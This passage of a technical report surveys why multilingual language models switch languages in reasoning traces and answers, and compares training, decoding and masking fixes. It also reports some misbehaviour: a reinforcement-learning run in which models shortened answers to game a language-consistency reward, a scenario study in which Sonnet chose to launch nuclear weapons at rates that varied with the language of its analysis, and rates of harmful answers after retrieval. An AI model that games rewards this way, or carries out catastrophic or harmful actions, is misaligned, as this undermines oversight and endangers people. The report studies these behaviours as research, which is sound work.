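Shafique and Marchisio also tested how a problem's difficulty affects the language of the output, in the same experiment that produced the quantization results described earlier. They used PolyMath, a set of math problems at four levels: school math, high-school and university math, competition problems, and top Olympiad and frontier problems. They tested five reasoning models and three other models in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. Each prompt asked for both the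 trace and the answer in the language of the problem.

They found four patterns:

- **The model keeps to the requested language.** Phi-4-mini-reasoning stayed in English on nearly all English problems, even as its accuracy fell from 94% at the easiest level to 14% at the hardest.
- **The model never uses it.** Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had a TC of 0% in Arabic at every level.
- **Consistency declines gradually.** In Russian, the TC of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 97.1% at the easiest level to 86.7% at the hardest.
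- **Consistency collapses.** In Telugu, the same DeepSeek model's TC fell from 99.2% to 11.7% between the two easiest levels.

Shafique and Marchisio define a "breakdown" as a drop of at least 30 percentage points between neighboring levels. The table shows how many of the eight languages had a breakdown and how many scored below 90% at the hardest level.

| Model | TC breakdown | AC breakdown | TC below 90% at hardest level | AC below 90% at hardest level |
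|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct (no trace) | – | 0 | – | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (no trace) | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B (no trace) | – | 0 | – | 0 |

A model can have a zero in the first column and still be unstable. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had no TC breakdown in Arabic because its TC was already zero on the easiest problems. OLMo's traces were rarely in Chinese at any level, but its answers to Chinese problems were in Chinese 77.6% of the time at the easiest level and 13.9% of the time one level up.

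Results for the two Phi models suggest that training for reasoning can make a model worse at answering in the requested language. The reasoning version was roughly twice as accurate as the ordinary one (32.5% against 15.6%), but it had a low AC in many more languages. This problem is avoidable, since both Qwen3 models kept their answers in the requested language.

### Better scores on harder problems

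Accuracy normally falls as problems get harder. But in three languages, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was more accurate at the second difficulty level than at the first, and it stopped reasoning in the requested language at that same point.

| Language | Accuracy, first level | Accuracy, second level | TC, first level | TC, second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% | 50.9% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
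| Swahili | 4.5% | 35.7% | 89.9% | 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% | 41.9% | 99.2% | 11.7% |

The share of answers in the user's language (AC) also fell, from 98.1% to 0.5% in Bengali and from 85.3% to 1.6% in Swahili. Someone who checked only whether the answers were correct would see an improvement and miss the change of language.

Shafique and Marchisio propose that the model solved more problems by shifting to a stronger language. This is plausible, especially for Swahili, in which the model could hardly do school math. But the two levels contain different problems. The easiest are often stories, like the one about the duck eggs, and a model that reads Swahili badly may misunderstand them. Harder problems may rely more on formulas, which look much the same in any language. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to give the model the same problems and vary only the language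 of the trace.

In a further test, the researchers let two of the models choose their own reasoning language, as long as the answer was in the requested one. This did not improve AC, which at the hardest level stayed below 90% in six languages for the DeepSeek model and in seven for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Average accuracy did not improve either, perhaps because both models had already been ignoring the instruction about reasoning language on most hard problems.

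The largest model in the study has 30 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, and all the problems are mathematical. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that difficulty had a similar effect in logic puzzles and in exam questions on several sciences. They used entropy to measure how much each trace mixed languages. In a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, entropy rose from 0.11 for elementary mathematics to 0.32 for high-school and 0.39 for college mathematics. Final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, so the collapse of AC in the smaller models may not be typical.

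### How a reward for correct answers favors switching

Reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model trained this way with rewards that depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace.

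DeepSeek used a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a Ukrainian problem. It reasons in Ukrainian in ten, two of which are correct, and in English in six, four of which are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The average is +0.60 for the English attempts and −0.36 for the Ukrainian attempts. Training therefore pushes the model toward English, although the reward does not depend on language. The next group will probably contain more English attempts,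 so the shift can reinforce itself.

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on school math problems translated into Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's output fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, while accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. When training restricted the model to more probable tokens, the output stayed 81.9% Ukrainian and accuracy reached 64.2%. So about ten of the 17 percentage points gained did not depend on switching to English. The restriction also limits which solutions a model can discover, so the other seven points may not all come from the switch.

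Training on harder problems can also make a model switch languages. After training on school math problems in Korean, a small Qwen model wrote 94.0% of its words on such problems in Korean. A second version, also trained on harder problems, wrote only 14.5% in Korean. It also used much less Korean on general-knowledge questions, so the switching was not limited to math.

The languages affected varied between models. Llama switched from Ukrainian to English but mostly kept to Thai, and Qwen did the reverse. The paper classes both languages as low-resource, so a shortage of training data cannot be the whole explanation, as with off-target translation.

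Comparisons of finished models are less clear. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* found language mixing in 10.9% of R1-Zero's answers to Chinese problems and 27.1% of DeepSeek-R1's, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 specifically to mix less. The paper suggests that R1 may have unexpectedly mixed more because of the sampling settings used in the test, which always picked the most likely token. Tracking a single model through training is more informative, and when the researchers did this with a small model, mixing increased steadily.

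### The language-consistency reward

To reduce mixing in R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

A trace with 900 Chinese words and 100 English ones would get a language reward of 0.9 if the target were Chinese. DeepSeek added this reward to the others. In the Ukrainian example, giving each Ukrainian trace a full point and each English trace none would change the average advantages to +0.40 for Ukrainian and −0.67 for English. But a wrong answer reasoned in Ukrainian would then get the same total reward as a correct one reasoned in English, which suggests how the language reward could reduce accuracy.

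DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually deteriorated during training without the reward but remained stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. This small drop in one small model is weak evidence that mixing languages helps reasoning.

The reward also did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues still found mixed-language traces in R1, and DeepSeek warns in its report that R1 may reason and answer in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese.

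Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, ran a much larger test with nine models of up to 8 billion parameters and 11 training languages. They rewarded some models for reasoning in English and others for reasoning in the language of the prompt, but only when the answer was correct. When models in the second group were trained and tested in a single language, they used that language in 94.9% of traces.

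Rewarding English gave higher accuracy than rewarding the native language, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. A reward can only reinforce something the model already does occasionally, so the researchers tried native-language rewards only where at least 2.5% of the initial traces were in that language. The averages therefore omit some of the hardest cases.

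Some language-consistency rewards don't apply to the trace. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) points out that CURE-Med, a training method for medical reasoning in 13 languages, checks only the language of the final answer. Such a reward could improve AC without changing TC.

### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

The claim that a model reasons better in English than in a language it knows less well is easy to confuse with the claim that combining languages is better than using any one of them. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

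In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) made models start each reasoning trace with a sentence, written in the requested language, saying they would think in that language. On problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, this raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46.3% to 97.9% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. On easy school problems, it slightly improved accuracy.

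Training can reduce this loss in performance, as Dobler and colleagues' smaller gaps suggest. *MET* (2026) reports a similar result for moral reasoning. Before training, telling the model to reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. Training raised the share of such reasoning from under 1% to about 90%, and the trained model scored 1.23 points higher than the original had without the instruction. Because the training also taught the task itself, the gain shows only that a model reasoning in the user's language can do at least as well as the original, not that reasoning in that language is better.

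The main evidence that mixing itself helps reasoning comes from *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. When the researchers blocked all English words while QwQ-32B-preview solved Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. They conclude that mixing is a deliberate strategy that improves reasoning. Some of their examples of mixing do look useful. In one, the model used the English word "undefined", which is a single token and more precise than the Chinese alternatives.

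But the same experiment casts doubt on this conclusion. Without restrictions, the model was about equally accurate on the Chinese and English versions, and it hardly ever mixed languages on the English ones. Mixing therefore seems to have been better than Chinese alone but no better than English alone. The researchers also acknowledge that blocking tokens may harm a model by forcing it into unusual wording. On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better when restricted to Chinese.

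The team then trained a small classifier to predict whether each switch would help, and used it to allow, block or force switches. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the exam questions. These gains are encouraging but not conclusive, because they varied across five random splits of the data, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 points.

Wang and colleagues tested the two claims more directly by restricting the scripts a model could use in its trace, though a script is only a rough stand-in for a language. For logic puzzles in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy improved when the model had to reason in the Latin alphabet or in Chinese characters. Allowing both scripts was no better than allowing one, which suggests that the benefit comes from reasoning in a stronger language, not from combining languages. For puzzles in English, French and Chinese, keeping to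 the script of the question worked about as well as leaving the model unrestricted.

Other results are mixed or weak. A 2025 study by Xie and colleagues, which both of these papers cite, found that a small model solved logic puzzles better when it did not mix languages. *x1* (2026) reports that more mixing was associated with a slightly larger net benefit on two sets of math problems (0.26% against 0.21% on one, and 0.85% against 0.11% on the other). This is a correlation, and differences in the problems, such as their difficulty, could have affected both the mixing and the benefit.

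Deliberately mixing languages looks more promising. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) trained models to reason in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases this worked better than reasoning entirely in either language, probably because translating the key terms can lose information. Models can also mix languages in a similar way without being trained to. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025), a model tuned on English reasoning wrote at least 92.5% of its sentences only in English, and most of the others quoted a phrase from the question before discussing it. A score that penalizes every foreign word would count these quotations as errors.

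### What a test of final answers can miss

Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking would do well on a test of whether its answers are in Arabic, although none of its traces were. If a product displays the traces or passes them to other software, a test of the answers alone leaves out much of the text the model produces. A developer who reports one figure for language consistency should say whether it covers the answers, the traces or both.

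Easy test questions can also hide a problem. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had an AC of 98.1% on the easiest Bengali problems but only 0.5% one level up. Averaging across levels can be just as misleading. The model's TC in Bengali was 26.2% over all four levels, but 97.9% on the first and 1.6% on the second. Qi and colleagues saw the same problem with the 32-billion-parameter model, which reasoned in the requested language 94.0% of the time on school problems but less than half the time on AIME. Developers need results for each level of difficulty, including questions as hard as the ones their users ask.

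The language of a trace also determines who can check it. Qi and colleagues argue that users can oversee a model's reasoning only if they can read it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats an English trace in a product for Greek speakers as a defect, even if the answer is correct. A developer whose reviewers read only English might prefer the English trace. A trace that switches between Greek and English could be hard for both groups to check.

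Testing across languages is still necessary when a model reads the traces. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), four models judged solutions to Turkish and Portuguese problems and wrote 78 to 100% of their judgments entirely in English, whatever the language of the trace. A person checking such a judgment may need to know both languages, though the use of English does not mean that the models misread the traces. A reader or classifier that performs well on English traces may perform worse on traces that mix languages, and results from English traces alone cannot rule this out.

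## Can unrequested switching be prevented?

Developers can make unrequested switching much rarer, but none of the methods tested so far rules it out for every language. Most of them make wrong-language tokens less likely, but the sampler can still pick one. Masking sets the probability of certain tokens to zero. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026), which uses masks to keep generated programs grammatical, draws the same distinction between masking and methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. Only masking can guarantee anything about the output, and any wrong-language token missing from the list of masked tokens can still appear.

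### Temperature and beam search

A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the probabilities favor the highest scores:

probability of token i = exp(logit of i ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(logit of j ÷ T) over all tokens j

At a temperature of 1, the sampler in the invented "quick brown fox" example has about a one-in-six chance of picking the Chinese word for "fox". At 0.5, the top three English candidates have a combined probability of 84.7%, which exceeds the 75% cutoff, so the Chinese word drops out. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding).

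Marchisio and colleagues tested Command R on monolingual prompts at different temperatures. The table gives the word-level pass rate (WPR) for the six languages that do not use the Latin alphabet.

| Temperature | Average | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| 0.3 | 96.3% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| 0.7 | 94.2% | 91.8% | 90.3% |
| 1.0 | 86.5% | 74.5% | 74.7% |

Shrinking the nucleus by lowering the cutoff from 75% to 10% had a smaller effect, raising the average from 96.3% to 97.4%. Neither change adds computation, but they make answers less varied and cannot help when the most likely token is in the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* found that the wrong-language token ranked first at 56.7% of confusion points in Qwen3-8B. Greedy decoding therefore reduced the share of that model's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

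Beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each one, and retains those with the highest total probability. Keeping ten partial answers instead of one raised Command R's monolingual WPR from 97.8% to 99.0% but lowered its cross-lingual line-level pass rate (LPR) from 74.1% to 68.4%. The drop was largest for languages outside the Indo-European family, from 73.9% to 65.6%, possibly because a complete answer in English often has a higher total probability than one in Korean, and a wider search is more likely to find it.

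Marchisio and colleagues suggest that beam search may be an effective remedy, partly because its best cross-lingual LPR (74.1%) was higher than the best from sampling (68.2%). But the 74.1% came from a beam size of one, which is greedy decoding. Wider beams also require more computation.

### Prompts and examples

Naming the language in the prompt can help enormously. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* had Llama 3 8B Instruct summarize news articles in eight languages. When the prompt did not name the language, over 90% of the summaries were in the wrong one in every language except French, where the figure was 40.6%. When it did, the error rate ranged from 0.2% in French to 27.3% in Korean. (The Japanese result is doubtful. Supposedly 98% of the first set of summaries were in the wrong language, yet they matched the Japanese reference texts about as well as the second set did.)

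A general warning against mixing languages helps much less. *Language Confusion Gate* tested a prompt that defined language confusion and showed a Korean sentence containing the English word "yard" beside a corrected version. With this prompt, the rate of stray Chinese or Japanese characters in Qwen3-8B fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. Such a prompt may give the model no new information, because the model already writes nearly all of each answer in the right language.

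Another option is few-shot prompting, which puts a few sample requests and answers before the real request. Marchisio and colleagues chose five pairs of prompts and answers in English and translated them with Google Translate. They deliberately left out the language the answer should be in, so the examples demonstrated the task without showing the model which language to write in.

| Model | Examples | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
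|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | None | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| Command R | One | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| Command R base model | None | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| Command R base model | One | 94.1% | 90.7% |
| Command R base model | Five | 99.0% | 95.0% |

Examples helped the base model in both settings, probably because it had never learned to answer requests. For Command R, a single example fixed nearly half of the cross-lingual failures but caused failures in almost a third of monolingual answers. The example appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation, so the model may have continued in the example's language. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that Command R+ usually kept to a conversation's earlier language, even when a system prompt told it to match the language of the latest message. An operator could add the example only when a user asks for an answer in another language, but the software would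 have to recognize such requests.

### Training against the wrong language

Adding multilingual examples to instruction tuning removes most line-level errors, as the experiments with Command R showed. But such training only makes good answers more likely and does not directly penalize bad ones. In *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) found that during the pretraining of two small models, SmolLM2 and OLMo 2, the probability of Korean answers rose, but so did the probability of wrong-language versions of them.

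The researchers then tuned both models on pairs of answers to Korean prompts, one in Korean and one in English. They used ORPO, a method that makes the preferred answer, here the Korean one, more likely and penalizes the other. At a temperature of 1.2, the share of OLMo 2's sentences that were at least 90% Korean rose from 30.4% to 98.8%. But ordinary tuning on the Korean answers alone did almost as well, so the penalty may not account for most of the gain.

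Lee and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on a Korean multiple-choice test, but *Language Confusion Gate* reports a significant loss in larger models trained with ORPO. On a multilingual knowledge test, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.1% to 43.2% for Llama 3.1 8B.

ORPO penalizes a whole answer even if only one word is wrong. *TLPO* instead trains the model only at the confusion point. It takes the 16 most likely tokens there, checks which would lead to the wrong language, and gives each token an advantage:

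advantage = p × (r − m) ÷ Z

Here p is the token's probability, r is its reward, m is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose the only candidates are two Korean tokens, with probabilities of 50% and 20%, and a Chinese token with 30%. If Korean tokens get a reward of 1 and Chinese tokens get 0, m is 0.7 and the advantages are +0.36, +0.14 and −0.50. Training lowers the Chinese token's probability and raises those of the Korean tokens in proportion to their original values, which should disturb the model's other knowledge less.

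The table compares the methods on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. An answer is clean if it contains no words in the wrong language. The first score ignores English words, and the second counts them as errors. For each scoring rule, the table also gives average accuracy on a range of other tests. DPO is another form of preference training.

| Method | Clean, English ignored | Accuracy | Clean, English an error | Accuracy |
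|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Ordinary tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

When English was allowed, *TLPO* cut the error rate from 3.3% to 0.8% with almost no loss of accuracy. Ordinary tuning reduced language errors about as much but lowered accuracy by nearly eight points, although better training examples might have reduced that loss. Training the models to avoid English as well lowered accuracy further, even with *TLPO*. Much of that English was probably legitimate, such as abbreviations and technical terms.

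The team also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for answers free of language confusion, but left out the results because the answers kept getting shorter. A shorter answer has fewer words that could be in the wrong language, so a model can get a higher reward by writing less.

### Suppressing a language inside the model

*Qwen-Scope* looks for the internal signal that precedes a switch. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a dictionary of tens of thousands. To find the features for Chinese, the method gives each one a score:

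score = average activation on Chinese text − average activation on text in other languages

The highest-scoring features respond strongly to Chinese and weakly to everything else. In all five models tested, the main Chinese feature rose over the tokens leading up to an unrequested switch into Chinese. Software can suppress the feature by subtracting some multiple, λ, of its direction d from the hidden state h:

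new h = h − λ × d

In one case study, a Qwen3 model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt, and suppressing a single Chinese feature kept the answer in English. In a larger test, stronger suppression (a higher λ) prevented more switches into Chinese, while suppressing an English feature made little difference. This is good evidence that the Chinese feature contributes to the switches. But the researchers intervened at the token just before a known switch. A live system would have to predict the switch or suppress the feature all the time.

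*SASFT*, the earlier paper behind this part of *Qwen-Scope*, explains that constant suppression can harm the model's other abilities. The same language features also appear in earlier layers, so suppressing them takes either a large change to the last layer or changes to several layers, and both carry this risk. *SASFT* therefore suppresses the features during training, by adding a penalty whenever a feature for an unwanted language rises above its usual level for the language being written. The table shows the percentage of answers containing any unrequested text in each language, after ordinary tuning and after tuning with the penalty, on the larger of two training sets.

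| Model | Chinese | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.22 | 3.45 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 → 0.41 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.81 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 → 0.28 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.57 → 0.46 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 → 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.07 |

Across both training sets, the penalty cut switching by more than half in 23 of 30 comparisons. But the researchers trained a separate model for each unwanted language, so the results do not show how well one model could avoid all three. The single zero means only that no Korean appeared in that test.

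After training with the penalty against Chinese, Qwen3 8B lost 2.1 points on a knowledge test and 2.9 on a commonsense test but gained 2.4 on a coding test. *Qwen-Scope* therefore slightly overstates the results when it says that the penalty maintains or marginally improves performance on other tasks. Nie and colleagues' neuron editing had similarly uneven side effects. The benchmarks in *Qwen-Scope* do not show whether the model can still quote Chinese in an English answer when asked.

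### Boosting and banning tokens

Software can also change the logits just before the sampler picks a token. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* adds a constant, α, to the logit of every token in the expected script. This multiplies the odds of picking one of those tokens by exp(α) and leaves their probabilities relative to one another unchanged. If there is a 40% chance of picking a Korean token and α is 2, that chance rises to about 83%.

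Boosting cut the share of wrong-language summaries from 27.3% to 10.4% in Korean and from 9.1% to zero in Chinese, compared with the explicit instruction alone. The share stayed at 0.2% in French, as expected, since boosting Latin letters favors English as much as French. Boosting did not measurably slow the model, but a variant that boosts only when the model's choice of language is uncertain ran about 27% slower.

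A mask instead sets a token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. *CHERRY* (2026), a report on a family of Korean models, labels every token in the vocabulary by script and lets each request specify which scripts to allow. Code, digits, symbols and some other tokens are always allowed. The mask added less than 0.25% to the time per token.

Even this strict mask let some Korean characters through when it allowed only Latin script on a Korean prompt, though their number fell from 46 to 9. The mask exempts fragments of a character's numerical encoding, which the tokenizer can assemble into the full character. The Korean prompt was one of only four small tests, two of which produced no foreign characters even without the mask. The report also notes that a script mask cannot stop foreign words spelled in permitted letters.

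Shared scripts make it hard to guarantee that a model will write only in certain languages. Suppose a developer claims that a model's output is limited to English, French and German. A mask that allows only Latin script would block Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian, but it would still allow Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian and most Turkish and Vietnamese words. Blocking tokens by language would not work well either, because tokens such as "de" and "in" occur in many languages.

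A strict mask also blocks text that the user wants. A Korean answer may need a company's name in Latin letters, a quotation from an English contract, or a few lines of Python. Exempting code helps only if the software can tell which tokens belong to code, and Python keywords use the same letters as ordinary English.

*(G)I-DLE* (2025), a study of Korean text, warns that masking can make the remaining text worse when the banned tokens held much of the probability. If an English term has a 90% chance and the Korean alternatives share the other 10%, the mask forces the model to use a word it rated as unlikely. Masking within a word is especially risky. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), a stress test that blocks the words a model would normally use, reduced Gemma 3 12B's accuracy to 1% by masking in the middle of words. Masking only at the start of words left accuracy at 81%, even though it was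 done much more often. The test did not involve foreign languages, but it suggests that a language mask should usually act before a word begins, although such a mask would miss switches within a word.

*Language Confusion Gate* tries to avoid these problems by masking tokens only when necessary. At each step, a small network reads the model's last hidden state and predicts which groups of tokens are acceptable next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or everything else. If the sampler could pick a token from a group the network rejects, the gate masks that group. Masking can work because a token in the right language was among the top three candidates at 99.3% of Qwen3-8B's confusion points.

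The network learns from the model's own predictions, corrected for their bias toward languages with more training data. A token's logit depends partly on the magnitude, or overall size, of the vector that represents it. In Qwen3-8B, very large magnitudes are much more common among Chinese, Japanese and Latin-script tokens than among those of other scripts. Dividing the logit by the magnitude removes the advantage this gives those tokens. The table shows the percentage of translations with stray characters before and after the researchers added the gate.

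| Model | Chinese or Japanese | Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 → 0.0 | 4.4 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 → 0.1 | 12.1 → 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 → 0.4 | 8.4 → 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.5 |

Translation quality did not decline, and most changes on other tests were small. But the gate removed some legitimate English. In translations where human annotators had judged Qwen3-8B's use of English to be natural, it blocked the English 13.3% of the time.

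The gate's masks do not guarantee the language of an answer. Its network can make mistakes, and the gate never masks the "everything else" group, which includes Russian, Arabic and Korean. The gate also always allows the script of the previous word, so a switch that gets through can continue. Like the other groups, "Latin" covers many languages, so the gate cannot stop an English answer from turning into Spanish.

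### Checking the finished answer

A developer can also run language identification on each finished answer, without changing the model. If the software detects the wrong language, the system discards the answer and generates another.

Suppose 1% of answers are in the wrong language and a check catches 95% of those. Of 10,000 answers, 100 are in the wrong language, and the check misses 5. If the other 95 are replaced with answers in the right language, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.05%.

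But if something in the prompt caused the error, a retry may fail too, and at a temperature of 0 it will normally produce the same answer. If half of all retries fail and the system keeps trying, the final error rate doubles to about 0.1%. A retry should therefore change something, for example by naming the language explicitly or masking the unwanted script. After two or three failures, the system could show a prepared message in the expected language.

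The 95% figure also depends on the kind of error. Suppose that 80 of the 100 wrong answers are entirely in another language, and the check catches 99% of those. The other 20 each contain a single foreign word, and the check catches 10% of those. About 19 errors would then get through, a rate of 0.19%. A check that skips lines of four words or fewer, as the Language Confusion Benchmark does, would also miss short headings and one-word answers.

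If the check wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 correct answers, the system discards 99 good answers along with the 95 bad ones. Replacing them adds only about 2% to the computation spent generating answers, but each affected user waits roughly twice as long. False alarms would also affect some languages more than others. A detector that often mistakes Serbian for Croatian would keep rejecting correct Serbian answers, and some users might never get an answer.

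Combining a check with another method helps most when the two miss different errors. If a mask reduces the error rate to 0.1% and the check catches 95% of what remains, the final rate is 0.005%. But if both tell languages apart only by script, neither will catch Spanish in an English answer, since both languages use the Latin alphabet, and the check may catch almost none of the remaining errors.

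### Answers shown as they are written

Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the user may already have read text in the wrong language by the time a check at the end detects it. Deleting the text then does not undo any harm.

The system could hold back some text and check its language before showing it. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, holding back 100 tokens delays the start of the answer by two seconds. Holding back fewer tokens shortens the delay but gives the language detector less text to work with. A script check needs only one character, so it can stop Chinese in an English answer almost at once. Detecting Spanish in an English answer may take a whole sentence.

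When the system finds a switch in the buffer, it can go back to the confusion point and continue from there with the wrong-language token masked, rather than discard the whole answer. Nie and colleagues succeeded by replacing a single token, which suggests that this could work. However, their replacement came from a better-tuned model, and a system that used its own next most likely token might do worse.

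Delay matters less when the output goes to other software. A developer can check a complete tool call before running it and apply stricter rules than would be practical for prose. For instance, the system could reject any Chinese characters in a call that should contain only a program's name and a number.

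## Does the language of an answer change how safe it is?

No method prevents every unrequested switch, so it matters whether an answer in the wrong language is also more likely to be harmful. The most direct evidence suggests that it can be. In one experiment, four commercial models gave harmful answers to the same request more often when instructed to answer in Chinese or Hindi instead of English. But no published study appears to have measured harm in answers that switched language by accident.

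### Why translated prompts cannot isolate the answer's language

Most multilingual safety tests translate a set of harmful English requests and compare the answers. A Hindi request normally gets a Hindi answer, so the input and output languages change together. If the Hindi answers are more often harmful, the model may be worse at recognizing harmful requests in Hindi, or it may be less likely to refuse when it writes in Hindi. When a model accidentally switches to Hindi in an English conversation, the request is still in English, so of these two problems only the second would make the answer less safe.

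Separating these effects requires all four combinations of input and output language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used this design to study the language of a model's reasoning. The researchers gave Anthropic's Sonnet a scenario in which it could launch nuclear weapons, and told it which language to write its analysis in. The table shows how often the model launched them.

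| | Analysis in English | Analysis in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

Translating everything would have produced only the 93% and 7% figures, which could not have shown that the language of the analysis mattered more than the language of the prompt. The result also shows that switching away from English can make a model more cautious.

However, requiring a language can itself change a model's behavior. Without the instruction, Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs. Telling it to do all its thinking and analysis in English raised this to 93%, although it would presumably have used English anyway. A fair comparison between languages therefore needs the same kind of instruction for each.

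### An experiment that changed only the answer's language

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, made such a comparison using 296 harmful requests, each paired with a web page containing relevant harmful material. The model could either decline to open the page or open it, read the text and then write its answer.

In the main comparison, the request was always in English and the page was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The two conditions differed only in a line of the system prompt, which required an answer either in English or in the language of the page. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or higher as harmful.

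The models saw the language instruction before they decided whether to open the page, so it could affect which requests led them to open it. The researchers therefore counted only cases in which the same model opened the page for the same request under both instructions. In the four closed-weight models tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1), the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% with English required to 57.4% with the page's language required. The table gives the results by model size and by language, with 95% intervals for the change in percentage points.

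| Models | Page language | Harmful, English required | Harmful, page language required | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four closed-weight | Chinese, Hindi | 51.9% | 64.2% | +12.3 (9.2 to 15.5) |
| Four closed-weight | Igbo, Swahili | 48.5% | 49.9% | +1.4 (−2.2 to 5.1) |
| Two with 27–31 billion parameters | Chinese, Hindi | 53.8% | 66.3% | +12.5 (7.1 to 17.9) |
| Two with 27–31 billion parameters | Igbo, Swahili | 60.0% | 59.2% | −0.8 (−4.7 to 3.1) |
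| Four with 3–14 billion parameters | Chinese, Hindi | 81.4% | 79.6% | −1.8 (−5.2 to 1.6) |
| Four with 3–14 billion parameters | Igbo, Swahili | 78.6% | 65.4% | −13.3 (−18.0 to −8.4) |

Some of these averages depend heavily on one model. GPT-4.1's rate of harmful answers fell by 21.7 points in Swahili, which offset increases in the other three closed-weight models. Without GPT-4.1, the average increase in Igbo and Swahili was 9.2 points (5.2 to 13.3), so the small overall change does not show that these languages had no effect. The drop in the smallest models came from one of them, Qwen-2.5-3B. Without it, the change was +1.7 points (−3.8 to 7.6).

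The increase in the closed-weight models does not seem to come from the judge misreading other languages. When the researchers translated those answers into English and had GPT-4o rate them again, it rated 56.3% as harmful. With GPT-5.5 as a second judge, the share rated harmful rose from 48.7% to 54.1%.

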